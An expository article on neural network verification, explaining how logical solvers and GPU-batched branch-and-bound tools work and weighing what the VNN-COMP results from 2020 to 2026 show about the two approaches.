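# VNN-COMP's rules, benchmarks and results, and what they show about methods for verifying neural networks

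## Neural network verification and the two families of tools

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematically what a program can and cannot do. It aims to show that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a chosen set, or to find an input on which it does not. Testing can only sample such a set. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers built prototype neural networks to replace its lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged this insufficient for the networks, which could still fail between the tested points.

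The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In the first edition, teams ran their tools on their own machines. The second edition set common file formats and ran every entry on rented cloud machines of equal cost, as Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, and later editions have done the same. The tools compete on benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, each consisting of one network, one property to check and one time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seventh edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks with a total of 3,618 instances. Over the years, most of the top places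 have gone to tools that compute approximate bounds in bulk on graphics processors (GPUs), and few to tools that descend from logical solvers. Whether these results show anything conclusive about the two approaches depends on how each one works.

### The query

A neural network N turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values in the layer before it and passes them through an activation function, very often ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A verification query consists of the network, a condition φ on its input and a condition ψ on its output. The claim to prove is:

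for all x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ.

Tools work on the negation of the property, searching for an x that satisfies φ while N(x) violates ψ. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) label the two outcomes with terms from propositional logic solvers. SAT means that such an x exists, so the property fails, and UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

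The commonest property is local robustness. Take an image x that the network assigns to class t, and let every pixel change by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x if its answer never changes:

for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t.

Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. A counterexample is an altered image that the network labels differently. The difficulty of the query depends heavily on ε. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs on an ACAS Xu network. For one of them, their tool found a counterexample within distance 0.05 in 24 seconds, but needed 609 seconds to prove that none existed within 0.025.

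ACAS Xu is the other standard example. Its networks take five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and score five possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. One property applies when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. For every input in that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in just under eight hours of total computing time.

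The activation functions make such queries hard. Without them, a network would collapse into one linear function, and every query of this kind could be answered by linear programming, a routine method for optimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities. A ReLU has two linear pieces. It either passes its input through (active) or returns 0 (inactive). Once a tool has fixed the piece for every ReLU, the problem is linear again, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by turning arbitrary formulas of propositional logic into networks, so no tool is likely to be fast on every instance. The two families differ in how they avoid checking most of the combinations.

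### Bounding and splitting a small network

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the machinery:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1, with the property h(x) ≤ 0.6.

The graph of h is flat at 0 for negative x, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The property holds with a margin of 0.1. Nobody can draw the graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so a tool uses bound propagation, which passes ranges through the layers to compute limits that the output is guaranteed not to exceed.

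The crudest version passes intervals through the network. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. These ranges allow h to be as large as 1 − 2·0 = 1. This upper limit is correct but too loose to be useful, because reaching it requires x = 1 in the first term and some x below 0.5 in the second, and no single input can satisfy both.

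A better version keeps x in the expression by putting straight lines around each ReLU. When the input v of a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the ReLU is "unstable": it might be active or inactive. Its graph then lies below the chord u(v − l)/(u − l) and above every line αv with α between 0 and 1. For the first term l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The second term enters h with a minus sign and needs a line from below, ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α(x − 0.5). Together these give

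h(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

A straight line on [−1, 1] is highest at one of the ends, so the bound is |0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than intervals give, and with α = 1 it is 3. The best choice is α = 0.25, which makes the line flat and the bound 0.75. That is still above 0.6, so the property remains unproved, and no counterexample has been found either. The bound is loose because the chord allows the first ReLU to be 0.75 at x = 0.5, where its real value is 0.5. A tool that can only compute bounds like this is incomplete. Its proofs are valid, but it has to answer "unknown" on some true properties.

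Now split on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x exactly and needs no chord. The second is still unstable, so

h(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α.

At x = 0 this is α, and at x = 1 it is 1 − α. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives a bound of 0.5. If x < 0, both ReLUs are inactive and h is 0. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property without a split on the second ReLU.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The tool bounds a problem, splits it where the bound is too weak, and continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one of them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents splitting as the response to a false alarm, a bound that suggests a violation where there may be none. A tool is complete if, given enough time and exact arithmetic, it settles every instance it supports.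 In h, splitting the neuron is the same as splitting the input because the first ReLU takes x directly, but in larger networks the two differ. Splitting the input range works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for images most tools split neurons.

### Logical decision procedures

The older family comes from SAT and SMT solving. A SAT solver decides whether a formula of propositional logic can be true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain, for example, arithmetic. SMT solvers usually follow a design called DPLL(T), in which a search engine picks cases and a "theory solver" checks whether each is consistent. For ReLU networks, the theory solver is the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that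 plain DPLL(T) with simplex scales badly because it encodes each ReLU as a choice between two cases, and the search engine may call simplex on every combination of cases.

Reluplex, the procedure that Katz and colleagues introduced, delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can. In the example, it would call the two ReLU outputs f₁ and f₂ and look for values with f₁ − 2f₂ ≥ 0.6. Simplex might begin with x = 0, f₁ = 0.6 and f₂ = 0. These values satisfy the linear constraints but break the rule f₁ = ReLU(x), so Reluplex repairs this by setting x to 0.6. Now f₂ has to be 0.1, which lowers the output to 0.4. Raising f₁ to 0.8 brings the output back to 0.6, but then x has to be 0.8 and f₂ has to be 0.3. That would require f₁ to be 1.2, which is impossible because x ≤ 1. The repairs fail because no solution exists. Katz and colleagues let their tool split a ReLU only after five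 repairs, a threshold they found by trial.

The split produces the same two cases as before, and simplex decides each. For x < 0, f₁ is 0, and the output −2f₂ cannot reach 0.6. For x ≥ 0, f₁ equals x, and the other ReLU satisfies f₂ ≥ 0 and f₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Adding these inequalities gives 2f₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so the output x − 2f₂ is at most 0.5, below the required 0.6. Both cases are impossible, so the answer is UNSAT. The instruction to add the two inequalities is a small proof that anyone can check. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can write out such a proof for every case it rules out, as *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes. The sum is also the α = 0.5 line from the previous calculation multiplied by two, so the exact solver and the optimised bound both give an upper bound of 0.5 in this example.

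Solvers of this kind save the most work by ruling out cases without examining them. Each split narrows the ranges of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the rest. Conflict analysis lets the solver skip further cases. If a contradiction appears at the eighth nested split but follows from the first five, the solver can undo splits eight, seven and six together. On eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Among general-purpose tools, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none.

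### GPU-batched branch and bound

Branch and bound for neural networks also relied on linear programming at first, to bound each subproblem. Linear programming solvers run poorly on GPUs, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with bound propagation in *Fast and Complete* (2020). Passing linear bounds back through a network uses much the same matrix arithmetic as running or training it, which suits GPUs. Their algorithm keeps a pool of unproved subproblems. In each round it takes a batch from the pool (200 or 400 subproblems in their experiments), splits one ReLU in each, and bounds all the resulting halves in a single pass, adjusting the slopes α by gradient steps. It drops the halves whose bounds are good enough and returns the rest to the pool. For h, the pool would start with one subproblem, and the first round would prove both halves.

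Plain bound propagation is fast, but it discards most of the information a split gives about the input. Suppose a tool splits both ReLUs of h without recomputing their ranges. One of the four combinations has the first inactive (x < 0) and the second active (x ≥ 0.5). No x meets both conditions, but the tool uses only the formula h = 0 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − 2x and reports a bound of 3, at x = −1. It can't verify this empty branch, and it has no ReLUs left to split. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete for this reason, and had their tool fall back on linear programming in such cases.

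β-CROWN, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed most of the need for that. It adds each split condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. On the empty branch the condition is x − 0.5 ≥ 0, and adding twice a quantity that cannot be negative keeps an upper bound valid:

1 − 2x + 2(x − 0.5) = 0.

The bound drops from 3 to 0, and the tool closes the branch. If the tool raises the multipliers on both split conditions together, the bound falls without limit, which shows that the branch is empty. Any values of α and β in their permitted ranges give a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting them after a few steps without risking a false proof. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is complete. Their method became the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2021 and was still winning it in 2026.

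### Exactness against speed

A logical decision procedure does a lot of computation on each subproblem. It determines definitively whether the linear constraints can be satisfied, and often finds a reason that rules out other cases as well. GPU-batched branch and bound does very little computation per subproblem and gets only a one-sided bound, which may be too loose to settle the subproblem, but it computes hundreds of these bounds at once.

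Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with BaBSR, an earlier branch and bound tool built on linear programming, on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier. Both tools used the same rule for choosing splits and had an hour for each property.

| | Average subproblems | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, linear programming | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| β-CROWN, same splitting rule | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |

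Dividing the averages gives about 0.4 subproblems a second for BaBSR and over 2,200 for β-CROWN. β-CROWN went through 500 times as many subproblems and still finished in a tenth of the time. However, the comparison is limited as evidence about the two families. The BaBSR figures came from its developers' earlier runs on different machines, and BaBSR is not a logical decision procedure, since it solves linear programs but does not learn from conflicts. The table isolates the combined effect of the new bounding method and the hardware it made usable.

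Bounds that take less compute are not always looser. Wang and colleagues proved that, when the ranges of the hidden neurons are held fixed, the best α and β give exactly the bound that linear programming would. Their tool can also tighten those ranges as it runs, which an ordinary linear program cannot, and its bound may then be tighter. On a deeper network in the same test, β-CROWN needed an average of 205 subproblems, compared with 401 for BaBSR. A logical solver is therefore distinguished more by its use of conflicts and its checkable proofs than by the tightness of any one bound.

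### Other methods and mixtures

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU an on/off variable and passes the problem to a general optimiser such as Gurobi, which runs its own branch and bound and solves a linear program at every step. The method is complete and, like the logical solvers, it solves few subproblems, each carefully. Zonotopes and star sets describe the set of values a layer can produce. A zonotope is a symmetric shape given by a centre and a list of directions. Propagating zonotopes through a network in batches takes little computation, so tools built on them, such as PyRAT and CORA, work much like bound propagation, and both add splitting. A star set adds linear inequalities to the shape and can follow a ReLU network exactly, by splitting in two wherever a ReLU could be active or inactive. The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets and must solve linear programs to be exact. In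 2026, nnenum still ran on a machine without a GPU.

Few tools use only one of the two approaches. By default, Marabou computes CROWN-type bounds at every new state of its search and passes them back to the solver, according to Wu and colleagues. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some of the smaller networks. NeuralSAT, a regular entrant from George Mason University, combines the conflict learning of a SAT solver with bounds computed on the network, and runs on a GPU machine. The labels "logical" and "batched" describe a tool's main component, and the tool's rank is at best indirect evidence about that component.

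Many researchers nonetheless see branch and bound as the clear winner. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* calls it the state of the art and says that exact encodings for SMT or optimisation solvers cannot handle large networks. Brix and colleagues, who include organisers of the competition, concluded from its first three years that successful tools use GPUs and similar hardware to handle tight encodings of the problem efficiently. The results could mean that bounding many subproblems quickly is the better way to verify a neural network. They could also mean that the competition's networks, time limits, machines and scoring favour this approach, and that an equally reasonable contest would have favoured another.

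## The competition's record and the case that it shows a better method

The first of these readings is supported by the results, as α,β-CROWN won all six editions from 2021 to 2026. The only other edition, in 2020, was a friendly exercise without a winner. Teams used computers with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so Brix and colleagues consider that year's results incomparable.

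### Seven editions

The table lists each year's top three tools, the kind of machine each team chose and the core of each tool's method. "BaB" stands for branch and bound. An asterisk marks a place that a later correction changed or put in doubt. The row for 2025 gives only places and methods.

| Year | Tools | Scored benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5, without ranking | No winner (teams' own CPU machines) | – | – |
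| 2021 | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN: GPU; bound propagation, BaB | VeriNet: CPU; bound propagation and linear programs, BaB | ERAN: GPU; bound propagation, mixed-integer programs. OVAL: GPU; bound propagation, BaB |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | α,β-CROWN: GPU; bound propagation, BaB | MN-BaB: GPU; bound propagation with multi-neuron constraints, BaB | VeriNet: GPU; bound propagation and linear programs, BaB |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 | α,β-CROWN: GPU; bound propagation, BaB | Marabou*: CPU; constraint solving in the SMT tradition | PyRAT*: CPU; zonotopes and similar shapes, BaB |
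| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | α,β-CROWN: GPU; bound propagation, BaB | PyRAT*: CPU; zonotopes and similar shapes, BaB | Marabou*: CPU; constraint solving in the SMT tradition |
| 2025 | – | – | α,β-CROWN; bound propagation, BaB | NeuralSAT; conflict learning over computed bounds | PyRAT; zonotopes and similar shapes, BaB |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 | α,β-CROWN: GPU; bound propagation, BaB | Vibecheck: GPU; bound propagation, BaB (the organisers' general description of the best tools) | PyRAT: GPU; zonotopes and similar shapes, BaB |

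Bak and colleagues gave third place in 2021 to both OVAL and ERAN because the tools' order depended on how the organisers measured start-up time, which they subtracted from every run time. OVAL led by 582.0 points to 581.1 with one measurement per tool, but ERAN led by 643.4 to 581.8 with separate measurements for CPU and GPU modes.

A more serious problem is that the 2023 ranking counted unsound results. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) gives the original scores, which put Marabou second with 594.1 points, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. 100 of Marabou's points came from a benchmark of small vision transformers, on which it reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN only 79. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results on this benchmark were unsound. Marabou had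 passed the problems to the optimiser Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. Without those 100 points, Marabou has 494.1 and drops to fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN's total rises from 930.9 to 991.4, because it becomes the best tool on that benchmark. The organisers also published an alternative ranking, which penalises tools whose counterexample files gave a missing or wrong network output. It puts NeuralSAT third and PyRAT fifth, with α,β-CROWN and Marabou still in the first two places.

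The original 2024 ranking also contained an error. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that NeuralSAT and CORA had lost points for correct answers in an unexpected format, and they added updated results to the report. In the original regular-track ranking, α,β-CROWN had 1,200.0 points, PyRAT 1,000.8 and Marabou 751.0. NeuralSAT finished last with 0 points, although it had proved 489 properties. The table uses this original ranking, so its order below first place is not final.

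α,β-CROWN's lead has varied widely over its unbroken series of wins. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, and a tool's total is the sum over all benchmarks. The runner-up had 90% of α,β-CROWN's total in 2021, 80% in 2022, 64% in the original 2023 scores and 83% in the original 2024 scores. The 2026 result was very close, with 2,344.0 points for α,β-CROWN and 2,278.6, or 97% of that total, for Vibecheck, a tool from Stony Brook University. PyRAT was well behind both with 1,813.6.

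### What the organisers concluded

Brix and colleagues reviewed the competition's first three years and looked for what the leading tools had in common. In 2020 every team used only CPUs. In 2021 only one of the top four did, and in 2022 all of the top three chose GPU machines. The top two tools used branch and bound in 2021, and the top three did in 2022.

According to the review, GPUs sped up simple bound propagation and made it practical to approximately solve the linear programs that come up during verification. Branch and bound made these fast calculations more powerful because each split fixes one on/off variable of the exact mixed-integer program. A tool that bounds enough subproblems is therefore in effect solving that program, even if each bound is only approximate.

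The two best tools of 2022 also tightened the individual bounds, with constraints that tie several neurons together. The small network h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) shows why this helps. Bounding each ReLU separately gave an upper limit of 0.75, and it took a split to get below the required 0.6. Write f₁ for the first ReLU's output and f₂ for the second's. Because both depend on the same x, f₁ can never exceed f₂ by more than 0.5. With this one joint constraint, and the fact that f₂ is never negative,

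h = f₁ − 2f₂ = (f₁ − f₂) − f₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0 = 0.5,

which proves the property without any split. In a large network such constraints take effort to find. MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, computed them on the CPU and did its core bound propagation on the GPU.

The review concludes that successful tools use GPUs to handle tight encodings efficiently. It attributes their success to the combination of hardware and tight bounds, and does not compare them with logical decision procedures. People often cite the competition for the broader claim that numerical methods beat logical ones, but that claim also requires assuming that a logical solver could not make equally good use of the same hardware and bounds.

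The organisers have kept to this view. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, observed that the best tools "seem to converge" to GPU-enabled bound propagation with branch and bound. The 2023 and 2024 reports repeat this sentence word for word, and Ladner and colleagues again name this approach as the best in 2026. The description fits all of the top three tools in 2022, but in the original rankings of both 2023 and 2024, tools on CPU machines took second and third place. The repetition is therefore weaker evidence than four separate analyses would be.

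The machines that teams chose are better evidence for the organisers' view. In 2021 three of the twelve tools ran on GPUs, and all three finished in the top four. In 2022 the three tools on GPU machines took the first three places, ahead of the eight on CPU machines. The pattern did not hold in the original 2024 ranking, where CPU tools took places two to five and the three GPU tools other than α,β-CROWN came last, though two of them had wrongly lost points. By 2026 ten of the thirteen tools used GPUs, including all of the top eight. Two of the ten, PyRAT and NNV, had run on CPU machines in 2024. Their developers knew both options well and had good reason to pick the machine that suited their tool, so their switch is some evidence for the organisers' view.

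### How the winning team explains its success

The α,β-CROWN team, which has included researchers from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois and UCLA, has explained the tool's power in much the same way every year. It credits the combination of branch and bound with bounds that need little computation, can be improved by optimisation, and can be computed for many subproblems at once on a GPU.

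The 2021 tool used no linear programming solver because these bounds can be tighter than those from linear programming, as the team explained in the report by Bak and colleagues.

The winning tool relied mainly on GPU bounding but also used a mixed-integer solver. On networks where that solver was reasonably fast, the 2021 version ran it on the CPU to find the tightest possible ranges for as many hidden neurons as time allowed. The GPU handled the remaining neurons, and branch and bound started from the improved ranges. The team found this helpful on some benchmarks even though the GPU machine had weak CPUs. The 2026 version still needed a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks.

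The team added other techniques as the benchmarks changed. In 2022 it introduced cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the bound by excluding impossible combinations of neuron values. In 2023 it extended branch and bound from ReLU to other nonlinear functions. That year's contest included a benchmark on power grids, whose models contain sines, cosines and squares. α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score on it, with 18 proofs and one counterexample.

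The most interesting addition for a comparison with logical solvers came in 2024. The new technique, called BICCOS, derives cutting planes from subproblems that the tool has already verified. Suppose the tool has proved the property for every input that makes neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive and neuron 3 active. No counterexample can have that combination. With z = 1 for an active neuron and z = 0 for an inactive one, the tool can record this as

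z₁ + (1 − z₂) + z₃ ≤ 2,

and apply the inequality to other subproblems. The same fact in a SAT solver would be a learned clause: "neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 2 is active, or neuron 3 is inactive". The team presents BICCOS as a way to scale cutting planes to large networks without an external solver, but the idea is close to conflict learning. By 2024, then, the leading numerical tool was also reusing what it had learned from closed branches, the main strength of the logical tradition.

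The results allow a rough check of the team's explanation. Better bounds help a tool prove properties, but they matter less for finding counterexamples, which tools often do by searching directly for bad inputs. If α,β-CROWN wins because of its bounding, its lead should come mainly from UNSAT answers.

In 2021 and 2022, α,β-CROWN's lead over the other top tools came mainly from proving more properties. The top four tools of 2021 each found between 175 and 177 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 589 properties, VeriNet 542, ERAN 479 and OVAL 461. In 2022 the top three each found 227 or 228 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 723 properties, MN-BaB 585 and VeriNet 526. In the regular track of 2024, α,β-CROWN had 422 more proofs and 103 more counterexamples than PyRAT. These counts support the view that α,β-CROWN is better at proving properties, but they don't show how much of that is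 due to GPU batching and how much to cutting planes, mixed-integer programming or the choice of splits.

### The premises of the argument

The strongest case for GPU-batched branch and bound combines these results with the way the organisers run the contest. Since 2021 every team has had a machine of about the same price. Teams settled their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test instances, and the problems came from many research groups and companies. Under these conditions a tool built on this method has won every time, while the set of benchmarks kept growing and changing. The simplest explanation is that the method is better, but each step in this argument relies on an assumption that the rules alone do not guarantee.

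In 2022, each team chose from a set of machines that nearly all cost about three dollars an hour. A team whose tool could not use a GPU could choose a machine with many more processor cores. Defenders of the method can argue that price is the fairest measure available, since anyone who needs to verify a network has a limited budget. But this supports a conclusion about methods only if the CPU machines are as good value for logical search as the GPU machines are for bound propagation. If they are not, the contest compares one cloud provider's machines as much as it compares algorithms. Even if they are, a large change in the price of GPU time could alter the conclusion.

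The organisers allow teams to tune their tools for each benchmark. To limit how much this tuning affects the results, in 2021 they encouraged benchmark authors to supply a script that generates new random instances after tuning, and in 2022 they made the script mandatory. For example, the aerospace company Collins proposed a benchmark based on estimating how much longer an aircraft component will last. Its script picks new input points from a test dataset, so teams cannot prepare for the particular points used in the final run.

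The networks usually stay the same, however. Collins's benchmark has three, and teams can adjust their settings to each of them in advance. ACAS Xu doesn't randomize the inputs either, and its scored editions used the same 186 combinations of network and property. Random instances show that a tool did not simply store the answers, but a claim about methods also requires that the winning settings would work on networks the team had never seen, or that every team had tuned its tool about equally well. Brix and colleagues saw this limitation and suggested generating random networks as well, which would push developers to make their tools choose settings automatically.

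The benchmarks came from many groups. In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. From 2022 a team could submit or endorse up to two, so outsiders could contribute problems without entering a tool. The carmaker Changan proposed networks that pick out cars in photographs. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory supplied the power network models, and a group working on language proposed classifiers meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human.

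With so many contributors, no single team could design the whole contest to suit its own tool. But the number of contributors matters less than their independence. The argument holds only if they choose networks and properties because someone needs them verified, and if their choices do not favour problems the leading tools already handle well. If most contributors used the same kind of network, or tested their proposals with the same kind of tool, adding more contributors would do little to make the sample representative.

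The most persuasive part of the record is that the same method kept winning as the benchmarks changed. The largest network grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022, and the competition added vision transformers in 2023 and sentence classifiers in 2024. A method that suited only one narrow type of problem would probably have lost at some point.

α,β-CROWN's six wins are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be. The organisers have reused benchmarks. For example, the 2024 benchmarks for the image collections CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were reduced versions of those from 2022. The α,β-CROWN team also starts each year with a tool that already handles most of the older problems, while a new team has to build that support from scratch. Its lead in one year therefore makes a lead in the next more likely, whatever the merits of the method.

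If the winning tool's success is due to GPU-batched branch and bound, other teams that use this method should also do well, and several have. OVAL, from the University of Oxford, tied for third place in 2021 using its own GPU branch and bound framework, with β-CROWN bounds for many of its subproblems. In 2022, MN-BaB and VeriNet, from two other universities, took second and third place with the same general approach.

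Tools built differently should also do worse under the same conditions, but the record on this is less clear. PyRAT was the original runner-up in 2024 while running on a CPU machine, though it too used branch and bound. NeuralSAT, which combines the two approaches, came second in 2025. Its result fits the organisers' view that tight bounds and fast hardware matter, but it counts against the stronger claim that logical solvers' techniques have nothing left to contribute.

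## The case that the contest's design shaped the outcome

One can accept the competition's results and still dispute what they measure. On this view, the competition has mostly posed one kind of problem, with a single network, a small range of inputs and a simple condition on the outputs. Bound propagation suits such problems well, so its success there is weak evidence about verification in general. Several researchers, including developers of competing tools and organisers of the competition, have argued parts of this case, criticising the file format, the benchmarks and the scoring. It is a further inference that these design choices also decided the ranking.

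### Properties the old format could not express

From 2021 to 2025, benchmark authors wrote their properties in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's file format, as constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that benchmark authors cannot use this format to state that two networks agree, or to refer to a hidden neuron. Without special tooling, they also cannot state global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs to get similar outputs. The critics include developers of Marabou and PyRAT, who have a stake in the matter, but also Taylor Johnson, an organiser of the competition.

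The small network h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) can illustrate the problem. Its graph never has a slope steeper than 1, up or down, so a small change in the input causes at most an equal change in the output:

for all x in [−0.9, 0.9] and d in [−0.1, 0.1]: |h(x + d) − h(x)| ≤ 0.1.

This property compares two runs of h. To fit it into the old format, an author has to build a new network that takes x and d as inputs, contains two copies of h and outputs the difference between them. The new network has four ReLUs instead of two. The tool also has to account for how the outputs of the two copies vary together. If it bounds each copy separately, even exact bounds only show that each output lies between 0 and 0.5, which allows a difference of 0.5.

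In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of merging for two reasons. The merged file is no longer the network that people will run, and tools cannot share bounds between the copies. In the example, any range computed for a hidden neuron over [−1, 1] is valid in both copies, but the merged file doesn't record this, so a tool that reads it computes the range twice. Merging also prevents a logical solver from reusing its results. If the solver finds a contradiction that follows only from the network and the input range, it could otherwise rule out the same combination in the other copy without further work.

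Version 2.0 of the format lets authors declare several networks and mark one as identical to another, or as having the same structure but different weights. The second option helps compare a network before and after retraining. Authors can also refer to hidden neurons and to several separate inputs, such as an image and its metadata.

The competition adopted the new version of the format in 2026, but the change has hardly affected the main ranking so far. The regular track contained the benchmarks that at least half of the teams had voted for, and according to Ladner and colleagues, all of them were also available in the old format. Only four benchmarks, with 200 of the 3,618 instances, were available solely in the new format, and all four were in the extended track, which has its own ranking.

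Richer queries would not necessarily help logical solvers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares ways of splitting on relational queries. On ACAS Xu, SABRE, a tool that splits on relations between neurons, solved 67 instances, while two methods that split individual neurons solved 9 and 12. On a set of traffic-sign images, SABRE solved 33, against 23 and 24, but on CIFAR images the methods that split individual neurons solved more. A splitting rule that works for ordinary queries can therefore do badly on relational ones. Because SABRE also uses branch and bound, this is evidence against a common splitting rule, not against branch and bound in general.

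### Problems reshaped to fit

Authors often changed problems that did not fit the format or the tools, and several say so in the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

NN4Sys includes "learned indexes", neural networks that help a database find records. In the original design, the networks form a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which network to use next. Verification tools could not easily handle this switch, so in the benchmark they verify a single larger network, trained to do the whole job, instead of the original tree.

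In LinearizeNN, the network controls an aircraft as it moves along a taxiway at a steady speed. The property requires its output to stay close to a simple linear model:

Ax + b + l ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where l and u set the permitted error. These limits depend on the input x, which the old format did not allow. The authors added a skip connection, a path that carries the inputs past the other layers to the end of the network, and a linear layer to combine them with the output.

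The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf was reshaped the most to fit the contest's format. Its main network predicts the grid's settings using only matrix multiplication and ReLU, but the property to verify is that these settings roughly obey the physics of the grid, which involves sines and cosines. VNN-LIB could not express those, so the benchmark includes the physical constraints in the network as a second part. This simplified the property but made the network harder to verify. It also favored tools that support many kinds of network operation, such as α,β-CROWN, the only tool to score on the benchmark in 2023. But the sines and cosines would have been hard to reason about in the property too, so the reshaping mainly determined which part of a tool had to handle them.

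Other authors made similar changes. Two-level lattice networks have a special structure that allows very fast verification. They naturally consist of several parallel paths, but many tools accept only ordinary layered networks, so the benchmark's author stacked the paths into one network whose weights are mostly zeros. The cersyve benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics in a single network.

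Each reshaped problem has one network, ranges on its inputs and a simple test on its outputs, which is exactly the form bound propagation needs. This is strong evidence that the competition covers only part of what people want to verify, but weaker evidence of bias against logical solvers, because they accept the same form. Katz and colleagues, for example, tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu queries in this form. Reshaping removes any benefit a logical solver might get from a richer language, but it does not make the remaining problem harder for that solver alone.

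### Small regions and easy instances

Most benchmarks also cover only a small part of the input space. The cersyve team, from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, says that benchmarks based on MNIST, CIFAR and ACAS Xu check small regions around data points or part of the state space. The safety certificate in its own benchmark has to hold for every state the system can be in.

As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, a network only has to behave well on inputs it will meet in use. Nobody can define that set mathematically for photographs, so researchers use small regions around known examples. This choice may still favour methods that compute bounds quickly. In a small region, fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, so the bounds are tighter and a tool needs less searching, while learning from conflicts is most useful in a long search.

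A related complaint is that the instances have the wrong difficulty. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), argue that many have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable, and that the benchmarks lack variety because developers of verification tools supply so many of them. Their program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose the input v of a ReLU always lies between 3 and 7. The ReLU is always active and needs no split. ReluSplitter can replace it with

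ReLU(ReLU(v − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − v) + 4.5),

which still equals v. But each of the two inner ReLUs can now be active or inactive, so there seem to be four cases where there was one. On a benchmark of fully connected networks, this made verification more than five times slower on average. On two others, it turned instances that tools had solved in under 120 seconds into ones they could not solve in 1,200.

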